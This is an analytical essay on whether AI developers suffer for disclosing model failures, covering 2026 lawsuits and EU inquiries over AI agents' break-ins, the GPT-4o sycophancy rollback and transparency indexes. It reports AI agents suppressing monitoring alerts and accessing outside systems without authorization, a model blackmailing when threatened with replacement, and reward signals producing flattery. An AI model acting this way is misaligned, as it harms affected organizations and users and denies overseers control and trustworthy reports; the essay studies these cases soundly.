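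California has not sued Anthropic, which is the best reason to doubt that the state was punishing disclosure. Bonta had said in September that his office was "looking very closely" at both companies (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). Anthropic had published several detailed accounts of its models attacking real systems, including one in which it called its models misaligned. If voluntary admissions attracted lawsuits, Anthropic would have been an easy second defendant. Bonta could still sue it, but so far he has sued only the company with the more serious incident.

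At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly done to children and other users. A state official deciding which AI company to sue would also have had reasons to start with OpenAI regardless of which developer disclosed first.

OpenAI's candor did hurt it somewhat in the lawsuit, however. Bonta cited its October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited research OpenAI published about a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Safety researchers want developers to publish findings like these, but a lawyer at another company could reasonably point to this complaint when advising against publication.

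The lawyer would also have to consider what Bonta said about a lack of candor. His claim that OpenAI deceived the public is based on its reassurances, including that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight. He alleged that the full extent of its violations was unknown because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he also accused the company of stonewalling state investigations. Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

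OpenAI disputes this picture. Pusateri said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and would continue to cooperate with the attorney general. But The Next Web had reported in September that after OpenAI asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, researchers said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites it had not disclosed. Although OpenAI disclosed first, it may not have disclosed everything, so its case is a poor test of how a fully candid company would fare.

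As in Meta's case, part of the legal trouble comes from a gap between what the company knew and what it told the public. A developer can also close that gap by making fewer promises. Bonta's investigation did not stop OpenAI from publishing unflattering research in October and November. OpenAI's reports over the next year will be better evidence of whether the lawsuit has made it more cautious, because by then its lawyers will have seen how Bonta used its earlier reports.

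### Google, Meta and the European inquiry

Four days before California sued, a group of private organizations that includes the consumer group Public Citizen sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together, regardless of who had disclosed first. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Google and Meta, which disclosed later, and SpaceX, which was not among the four developers in Irregular's account.

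All five defendants face the same kind of claim, but the examples in the complaint are less evenly spread. After describing the Hugging Face attack, the plaintiffs list four more incidents on the opening page. Two involved OpenAI's agents, at an American university library and an Australian government health database. The other two involved Claude, which sent the Philadelphia tip and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. None involved Google or Meta. The plaintiffs have at least one of their most memorable examples because Anthropic reported it.

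The European Commission's inquiry is harder to explain by severity. In October its AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI Act, sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and Claude's unauthorized access to three outside organizations, and the Office sent them after judging the documents that the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient.

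A regulator that reads a company's account and asks for more may simply be doing its job, not punishing candor. The Commission had good reason to ask whether the breaches had affected organizations in Europe. But this approach puts the burden on companies that have published something to ask about. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems. Its case looked much like Anthropic's in July, with the same testing firm, underlying issue and number of victims. If the AI Office questioned Anthropic about its three break-ins but did not question Google, that would be the clearest sign of unequal scrutiny in the episode.

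Several things could explain the difference without any bias against candor. The AI Office could have contacted Google privately, or begun preparing its requests before Google's confirmation. By October, regulators also had more to ask Anthropic about, because it had disclosed a fourth incident and described its models as reckless, and the UK AI Security Institute had reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in a separate test. Gemini may also have done less damage. The public has no account of Gemini's conduct as detailed as the one Anthropic gave of Claude's, so it is difficult to argue that regulators should have treated the two companies alike.

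The consequences in Europe could still become more serious. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Fines could reach 3% of a company's annual sales. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during tests. But people familiar with the plans said the Commission could treat such incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

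So far, Anthropic has only had to answer the AI Office's questions. A formal investigation would be a much heavier burden. If the Commission investigates Anthropic over Irregular's tests but not Google, it should explain what Claude did that Gemini did not. Without an explanation, other developers could easily conclude that Google was wise to wait.

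## Did OpenAI pay for explaining the GPT-4o sycophancy failure?

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter people so heavily that they noticed within days. OpenAI therefore could not choose when to disclose the problem, unlike most of the developers involved in the 2026 break-ins, which took place out of public view. OpenAI withdrew the update and published two explanations of the cause, which users could not have learned from anyone else. Plaintiffs and state officials have since quoted those explanations against the company.

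### The update and the rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained, including one who wrote on OpenAI's forum that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. Some replies were more worrying. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, recounts a test reported by Bloomberg in which ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger to a user who requested them while pretending to have an eating disorder.

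By Sunday, OpenAI's staff had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, to reduce the flattery, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI published its first explanation on Tuesday, April 29, and a much longer one on Friday, May 2.

### How the flattery got through

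OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, and the training system scores them using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and likely to please users. The system then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, so the weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings probably pushed the model further toward flattery.

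OpenAI did not publish the weight it gave each signal, but a hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, even though it still scores lower on the primary signal. Training can therefore produce a flattering model without anyone at the company wanting one.

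OpenAI's checks before the release did not catch the problem. The model did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new version had learned to get good ratings of that kind, so a sycophantic model should do well on the test.

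Some of the staff who try out each model by hand said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of that process. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm that malicious users might do.

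OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back a model with good metrics because a few experienced testers had a bad feeling about it. It released the model and later wrote that this was "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release, even when the only evidence was a proxy measurement or testers' judgment. It also said it would announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

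### Two explanations, three days apart

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was about a quarter as long and included very little of this. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and admitted that it "fell short", but did not mention the testers' doubts, the missing sycophancy test or the decision to go ahead anyway. A reader could have concluded that nobody had seen any sign of trouble before the launch.

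In *30th April 2025* (Willison, 2025), Simon Willison called OpenAI's first post "relatively thin". He found it more notable that OpenAI had put anything on its news site at all, and said several journalists had already contacted him about the problem. An angrier user started a discussion of the post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, saying that it "sidesteps the core concern" and calling the model's flattery manipulation.

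Willison liked the second explanation much better. He wrote in *2nd May 2025* (Willison, 2025) that he was "delighted" with it and compared it to a good outage postmortem, the account a software company publishes after its service fails, explaining the causes and what it will change. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) also called it a postmortem.

But the additional detail also gave journalists something new to criticize. The Verge's headline was *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* (Roth), and the line below it was about the testers who had thought the model seemed off, a detail missing from the first explanation. These are only a handful of reactions, but they suggest that the longer account earned OpenAI more respect from technical readers and a worse headline.

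### What OpenAI could still have hidden

Anthropic could have left the blackmail result out of its system card, but OpenAI could not have hidden ChatGPT's flattery, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users with copies of their conversations. OpenAI also couldn't be the first to disclose the problem, since its users had already made it public.

But OpenAI could have kept the causes to itself. Its May postmortem disclosed the new reward signal, the testers' doubts and the missing test, none of which users could have discovered by chatting with the model.

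OpenAI had a good reason to make these admissions. When a company doesn't explain a failure, other people will, and the forum user had already suggested manipulation. It is easy to suspect a company of making its product flattering on purpose when it makes money from people continuing to use it. OpenAI's less sinister explanation was that ordinary changes had interacted badly and staff had trusted the wrong measurements. The admissions made this more believable, because a company inventing an excuse would be unlikely to add that its own testers had been uneasy.

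### The admissions in private lawsuits

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Fortune (2025) reported that they blamed GPT-4o's humanlike manner and tendency toward sycophancy. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) quoted OpenAI's admission that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, and that GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

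These words come from OpenAI's first explanation. The lawyers left out the start of the sentence about users' interactions, which limits the point to "this update". Adam died on April 11, about two weeks before OpenAI released the update, so he never used the version the company was describing.

Lawyers in two later cases used the same quotation. One plaintiff, Allan Brooks, says ChatGPT led him into the delusion that only he could save the world. On May 24, 2025, the chatbot described his ordeal as lasting three weeks, which would mean it began after the rollback. The other case concerns Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer who killed herself in July, about two months after the rollback. Her mother's lawyers wrote in Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) that OpenAI "knew exactly what it was doing", and then quoted the company's admission about what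 it had failed to account for.

Tech Justice Law's *A.Brooks Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025) also quotes the second explanation, using its passage about thumbs-up data to argue that OpenAI "deliberately adjusted" the model's rewards to favor user satisfaction over safety. OpenAI did choose to add the reward signal, but it said the sycophancy was unintended.

The plaintiffs could win without relying on the April update, since they argue that GPT-4o was dangerously agreeable before and after it. OpenAI's second explanation helps them by saying that the company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". A lawyer could use this to argue that OpenAI knew about the problem before the update, and possibly while Adam was still alive. This is probably the best example of the fuller explanation increasing OpenAI's legal risk. But the sentence that lawyers in all three cases quoted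 came from the shorter first explanation, so publishing only that one would not have prevented the quotation.

OpenAI's admissions are also a small part of these complaints, which rely mainly on the plaintiffs' own chat logs. An independent investigator used OpenAI's safety tools to analyze one of Brooks's conversations, and they flagged 83% of ChatGPT's more than 200 messages for excessive validation. Brooks would have had this evidence even if OpenAI had never explained anything. OpenAI said the Raines' original complaint contained selected portions of Adam's chats that needed more context.

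The lawsuits would therefore almost certainly have been filed without the two explanations, and most of what OpenAI could lose in them would be a penalty for its conduct. The penalty for candor is whatever amount the quotations from those explanations add to a settlement or verdict. That amount will be hard to measure and will depend partly on the rules about using admissions as evidence.

### How state officials used the account

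OpenAI's wording also reached government officials, partly through a July 2025 guide for policymakers in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* series. The guide described sycophantic answers as "overly flattering or agreeable", a phrase from OpenAI's first explanation. In December, a large group of state attorneys general sent a letter to 13 AI companies (Iowa Attorney General, 2025). Its definition of sycophancy closely follows the guide's and adds the list of harms from OpenAI's second explanation, including fueling anger and urging impulsive actions.

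The attorneys general wrote that "GenAI developers admit" that sycophancy can raise safety concerns. The account they cited was OpenAI's alone, but they sent the same letter to Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers. They asked all 13 companies to test for sycophancy before releasing a model, publish the results, keep a public log of incidents and describe the specific changes they made to training. OpenAI had already done some of this voluntarily in May. OpenAI's candor brought scrutiny and new requests to its rivals too.

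The officials could have identified the basic problem without OpenAI, since they also cited a 2024 paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, for the point that training on human feedback encourages models to agree with people. OpenAI's account added a real example from a product with half a billion users.

It also seems to have persuaded the attorneys general for a time that the flattery was an accident. They wrote that giving user ratings too much influence could make a model sycophantic "in ways unintended by the developer". But elsewhere in the letter they called sycophantic answers "dark patterns", a term for designs that manipulate users.

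This didn't last. Florida's attorney general, who had signed the letter, sued OpenAI in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls sycophancy a feature "designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations". PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that he also quoted OpenAI's April 2025 statement. At the same time, he accused the company of concealing serious risks, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks* (2026).

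Eight more states sued in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these states also treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to keep them engaged. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in as well. Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and West Virginia had signed the December letter.

Their main accusation, however, is that OpenAI said its products were safe when they were not. As one example, they cite an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. The promises in a postmortem carry the same risk. If OpenAI again releases a model over its testers' objections, lawyers could quote its May 2025 commitment to take such objections seriously.

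A coalition of 42 states had also subpoenaed OpenAI in June for records that included material on sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, from a lawyer's newsletter called The Innovation Attorney, connected this demand to the April update and OpenAI's own analysis of it. The connection is plausible, but by then officials had also read a year of news stories about people whom ChatGPT had allegedly harmed, so they would have had reason to ask about sycophancy even if OpenAI had rolled back the update without explaining it.

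### Findings that only OpenAI could have revealed

Some of the most useful evidence against OpenAI in these lawsuits came from other disclosures, which covered things users could not have seen. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, included GPT-4o's results on a new test. GPT-4o had scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single question, but it scored 73.5% in longer conversations, which are closer to how people use ChatGPT.

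The Raines' lawyers used the difference to argue that OpenAI had "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores" and "actively concealed" the danger. OpenAI could have published only the new model's results. When it published GPT-5.6 Sol's faults, OpenAI had a better successor to show. That probably helps less in court than in the press, because people who used the old model can still sue over what it did to them.

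Brooks's lawyers similarly used figures that OpenAI released in October 2025. The company had estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is more than a million of its 800 million weekly users. An individual plaintiff can produce only his own chat logs, and nobody but OpenAI could have counted these conversations across all its users.

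A cautious lawyer would therefore worry more about disclosures like these than about the sycophancy postmortem. If OpenAI had said nothing in April, plaintiffs would still have had their chat logs and could have supplied their own explanation. But if it hadn't disclosed the test scores or the weekly estimate, they would have lacked that evidence unless a court ordered OpenAI to produce it, and they might not have known to ask.

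OpenAI published the October figures anyway, two months after the Raines' lawyers quoted its April explanation and its GPT-5 system card against it. By then the public was worried about distressed people using ChatGPT, so the company may have thought silence would look worse. But if the Raine lawsuit made OpenAI more reluctant to release damaging numbers, it did not stop the company from releasing these.

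## Have developers become less transparent since 2023?

OpenAI and Anthropic kept publishing unflattering findings after critics, plaintiffs and officials had used earlier ones against them. But Goldman's worry in May 2025 was about the other companies watching, and the conduct of two developers can't show how the rest responded. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the broadest measure of openness across the industry, fell sharply in 2025. The fall is weaker evidence of concealment than it looks, because the researchers changed the test between editions and most of it has little to do with how models behave.

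### How the index works

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities scored the companies that build them in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. Each edition has 100 indicators, which are yes-or-no questions about what a company has disclosed, worth one point each.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, sorts its indicators into three groups. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, including training data, computing power, energy and cost. Thirty cover the model itself, from its architecture to its risks and safeguards. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model, which uses the developer forbids, and how it monitors misuse.

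The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on their flagship models. Seven wrote their own reports, answering each indicator. For the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent and checked its findings by hand. Two researchers scored every answer independently. They agreed 89.4% of the time and resolved their disagreements by discussion. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

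The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. IBM got 95 in 2025, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* said the best scores in 2023, which ranged from 47 to 54, "aren't worth crowing about".

### Why the average rose and fell

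Part of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. The first edition counted only public information. The second asked companies to submit reports, in which they disclosed information they had never published, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The public did learn more as a result, but a company that didn't submit a report the next time could lose points without becoming more secretive.

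The 2025 indicators were also harder to satisfy. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones, adapted 36 and left only nine unchanged. Previously, a company could earn a point by describing its model's abilities in terms as vague as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

The set of companies in the index also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered for the first time and averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49, so their addition accounts for about half of the 17-point drop.

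In 2025, 30% of companies agreed to submit reports for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), down from 74% the year before, according to the research group's own summary. One company that declined said it was not an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency did not suit a company selling to businesses, and a third said its staff were too busy. Companies that wrote their own reports scored 54 on average and the others 25, partly because only an insider can answer some of the questions, such as how the company organizes its teams.

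Anthropic wrote a report in 2024 but not in 2025, although its staff discussed the researchers' draft with them at length. Its score fell by five points, and the missing report could explain the entire drop.

OpenAI and Meta did disclose less in some areas. OpenAI named its computing provider, Microsoft Azure, in 2024 but not in 2025. For GPT-4, it had explained how it detects misuse and when it warns, suspends or bans a user, but its system card for o3 said much less about this. Meta's technical report for Llama 2 listed the behaviors it restricted in the model, but Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. None of these omissions concealed embarrassing model behavior in tests.

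### The six companies scored every year

Comparing the same companies over time removes one source of error. Six have been in all three editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | +41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | +27 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | −13 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 | −23 |

The six developers' average transparency score rose from 36 to 43 from 2023 to 2025. All six improved in 2024 and declined in 2025, when Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI lost 14 and the others each lost fewer than ten. Amazon and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells to businesses, made most of the gains over the two years. The average for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI fell from 44.5 to 38, entirely because Meta's and OpenAI's scores dropped.

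The harder questions lowered every 2025 score, but every company in the table except Anthropic benefited from writing its own report. The researchers gathered Anthropic's information themselves in both 2023 and 2025, so it gained ten points on a harder test without that advantage. Meta and OpenAI had the advantage and still scored lower than in 2023. They ranked first and second among the six companies in 2023 and now rank last and second to last. The wording of the questions is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

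Meta was more open about its AI models than any other company in the first edition in 2023, two years after Frances Haugen's leaks. This suggests that the leaks didn't make Meta secretive about everything, whatever they did to its research on teenagers. Wan and colleagues link the later losses in transparency to AI's change from a research field into a commercial market, which would give companies more reason to guard technical details from competitors.

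### Why the scores differ so much

IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. From differences like this, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concluded that a company's openness depends mainly on how much it chooses to prioritize transparency, not on industry-wide incentives.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to an industry safety group called the Frontier Model Forum, and their scores lie between 31 and 46, in the middle of the table. Based on these scores, Wan and colleagues also suggest that big developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. The researchers found no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose.

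The first inference, which would leave little room for a penalty for candor, wrongly assumes that IBM and OpenAI face the same incentives. Few journalists would write about a fault in IBM's Granite models, and Granite's customers are businesses that want documentation. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that sell mainly to consumers averaged 22.5. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap to business customers' need for information, since a company that builds a product on a model also takes on the model's risks. The same gap would appear if consumer companies were more afraid of bad press. A company's priorities may therefore partly reflect how much disclosure would hurt it.

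Companies don't cite bad publicity as a reason for withholding information, though a company that feared it would be unlikely to say so. Anthropic called the information proprietary on 27 indicators, Google acknowledged not disclosing information on 30, and Amazon acknowledged the same on 33. Google gave the most detailed reasons, including trade secrets, the risk that attackers could tamper with training data, and the lack of a standard way to report environmental impact. Wan and colleagues identify copyright lawsuits as a legal deterrent to describing training data. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. These lawsuits mostly penalize how companies obtained the data, but they give lawyers the same reason to advise silence as a penalty for candor would.

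### What the index barely measures

Only about half a dozen of the 100 indicators could bring an unflattering finding to light, and none of them covers alignment assessments. They cover the results of risk tests, whether outsiders could repeat those tests, how well the safeguards work, and whether the company discloses security and misuse incidents.

A company also gets the same point whether its results are alarming or reassuring. IBM met the indicator on risk tests with seven scores for a Granite model, from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception, where higher is better. The scores are useful, but they don't show what the model would do if someone threatened to replace it. IBM could still have scored 95 if it had run such a test and withheld the result.

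The researchers scored Anthropic on Claude 4, whose card reported the blackmail. It earned three of the five points for risks, the same as OpenAI's o3 and AI21 Labs' Jamba 1.6, so Anthropic got no extra credit for its notorious disclosure. It also earned only three of the 34 points for what went into the model. Anthropic was unusually frank about what Claude did but told the public almost nothing about how it was built, and a single score hides that contrast. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on developers' release documents, observes that the documents have to "make a technical system visible without disclosing the whole of its construction".

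Meta's decline is more relevant to candor than OpenAI's. OpenAI's overall score was 11 points below Anthropic's, but the two tied on both risks and safeguards. Meta lost 13 points on questions about the model itself, more than in either of the other groups of questions, and in 2025 it scored zero for describing its safeguards.

Of the 13 companies in the index, 12 published test results showing what their models could do. Only four, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, tested for risks before release and reported the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues point out that results about abilities help to sell a model, whereas results about risks could make lawsuits from injured customers more likely. This would mean that candor carries a penalty, but the researchers did not test this explanation, and some of the other nine companies may not have tested for risks before release.

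### Late and missing cards

A developer's own documents are better evidence about unflattering findings than the index. In the spring of 2025, readers of system cards worried when Google published the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro late and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one. OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo confirmed that the company had no plans to publish a system card for GPT-4.1, according to Daily AI Bites' *OpenAI Just Released GPT-4.1 Without a Safety Report*, although OpenAI had earlier described system cards as "a key part" of its approach to accountability.

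Reece (2025), a software developer and OpenAI customer, did not want to overreact but found the omission "a little concerning" because even an imperfect card gave him some transparency.

GPT-4.1 was less capable than the models OpenAI was documenting at the time, so customers probably missed little information about the limits of the technology when it came without a card. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, was Google's flagship, and its early customers had no card to compare with a rival's. Google's eventual card did little for its standing in the index, where Wan and colleagues gave the company one point out of five for risks, compared with three each for OpenAI and Anthropic.

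### How the developers compared in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is a more recent comparison. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a voluntary company survey. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so the grades don't reflect that summer's break-ins.

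The table sets two of the institute's grades beside Wan and colleagues' findings about the same companies' 2025 flagships. Alibaba represents the Chinese developers.

| Developer | Model scored in 2025 | Risk results reported at release? | Outside risk testers named? | Risk assessment, 2026 | Information sharing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Yes | Yes | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | o3 | Yes | Yes | C+ | B− |
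| Google | Gemini 2.5 | No | No | C+ | B− |
| Meta | Llama 4 | No | No | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 3 | No | No | D− | D |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | No | No | F | D |

Each of the top three companies did best on information sharing and worst on existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling far more capable AI. None of them did better than D+ on existential safety. If the panel is right, the leading developers are better at telling the public about their safety work than at doing it. That is some evidence that they don't hide bad news, but the information-sharing grade also covers disclosures that aren't embarrassing. For example, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with publishing its system prompts and its guidelines for how its models should behave.

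Google's grades suggest that, in the experts' opinion, it had narrowed the gap with OpenAI since its late card in 2025. But the two indexes use different standards, so a "No" in 2025 followed by a C+ in 2026 doesn't prove that Google changed.

The institute gave Alibaba an F for risk assessment and criticized it for having no published safety framework, but praised it for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency toward misalignment. A company can evidently report some unflattering behavior while doing poorly on nearly everything else. At xAI, the reviewers found "gaping holes" in the testing itself, so a thin report from xAI doesn't necessarily mean the company is withholding bad results.

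Meta moved up from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework and offering rewards to outsiders who find certain dangerous flaws. The institute also accused Meta of enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. Former employees are one of the few sources from which the public can learn about findings a company has withheld, so withholding them is less risky if those employees can't speak.

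The news coverage focused on safety pledges rather than transparency. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. Some of them cited what competitors might do, so fear of losing the race is a more likely cause than fear of publicity. But a company with fewer pledges also has less to answer for when it publishes a bad result, because the result is less likely to show that it broke one.

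The institute's grades are too coarse to show how the cards have changed. Anthropic's alignment assessment has grown since Opus 4, and its cards now routinely run to more than 200 pages. The LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* introduced one of that length with the words "As per usual". These cards also contain unflattering findings that got little attention. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed problems in some areas of child safety. It had mostly handled them by changing the instructions in its app and still hoped to fix them in training. Its card for Claude Mythos Preview included findings from Eleos AI Research, an outside group, and Anthropic later corrected them to match the group's latest report.

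OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is similarly candid. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, but that was a lesser model, so comparing the two exaggerates the improvement. Even so, OpenAI was clearly still willing to publish bad news about its most important product after a year of lawsuits.

### The departure of David Robinson

David Robinson quit OpenAI in the fall of 2026 after three and a half years. He led transparency work on the company's safety team and was responsible for the safety reports behind 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also dealt with the transparency index on OpenAI's behalf, since Wan and colleagues thank him by name. If OpenAI had been leaving findings out of its system cards for fear of headlines, he would have been well placed to notice.

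In an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, former OpenAI safety lead David Robinson wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks it needs. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. In an NPR interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026), he called the culture at OpenAI "broken".

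OpenAI answered that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin reported that OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model that same week because it had failed the company's own safety tests. The decision fits OpenAI's account of itself better than Robinson's, although one shelved launch doesn't show that staff had enough time for the others.

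Robinson's departure supports the view that weak safety reports result from haste rather than fear. The passages from his essay that reporters quoted describe a company that moves too fast, not one that orders its staff to remove bad results. He may be bound by confidentiality and may have kept quiet about disputes over particular findings. But he publicly said that his former employer was failing at safety, and accusing it of concealment would have strengthened his case.

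Haste and fear can also combine to keep findings out of a report. Someone with two weeks to finish one will leave things out, and is likely to omit findings that need a long explanation to prevent misunderstanding, as the blackmail test did. If OpenAI's launches left too little time for such explanations, its staff could have dropped awkward results without anyone deciding to hide them.

### Whether the timing fits

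Most of the measured decline in disclosure came before May 22, 2025, so the reaction to Claude Opus 4 can't have caused that part of it by discouraging other companies. Wan and colleagues contacted the companies in late April and scored the flagship models they had in May. Apart from Claude 4, most of the models and documents they assessed therefore predated the blackmail headlines. The companies could still add information until September, and their average score rose during that period.

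A penalty for candor also poorly explains which information developers stopped disclosing. They have most clearly cut back on information about computing power, training data and how they enforce their rules. Companies have a strong reason to hide the first two because of competition and copyright lawsuits, and hardly any because of bad press about a model's behavior. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers that have suffered most for their disclosures, now publish more about how their models misbehave than they did in 2023, when frontier system cards did not include today's kind of alignment assessment.

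The companies that Goldman worried about are harder to judge, because most of them had published so little that they had little to cut. Between the institute's winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+, Google's stayed at C, and xAI's fell from D to F. If the whole industry had learned from Anthropic's bad publicity to disclose less, these grades should have moved in the same direction. But the grades cover safety as a whole, and a company could have improved its framework while quietly dropping a test for blackmail.

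Companies may also have feared the penalty before May 2025, since they could guess how the public would react to a model that blackmails people without seeing a rival suffer for it. Those that reported no risk results that spring may already have been avoiding the penalty. The transparency index can't distinguish companies that withheld results from companies that never ran the tests. Its researchers could better separate the two by asking each developer, in the next edition, which alignment tests it had run as well as which results it had published.

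Changes in the law will make future comparisons harder. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. If their reports keep growing, it may be because the law requires disclosures that the companies would otherwise have withheld.

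## Does testing rival models side by side spread the scrutiny?

The transparency and safety indexes rely heavily on what developers choose to publish, so they can easily miss a fault that a company never tested for. A cross-developer evaluation can find such faults because one tester runs the same test on several developers' models and reports the results together. It might also reduce the penalty for candor. With such results, the user who left Anthropic because he "only" knew about its problems would have seen how OpenAI's and xAI's models behaved in the same situation.

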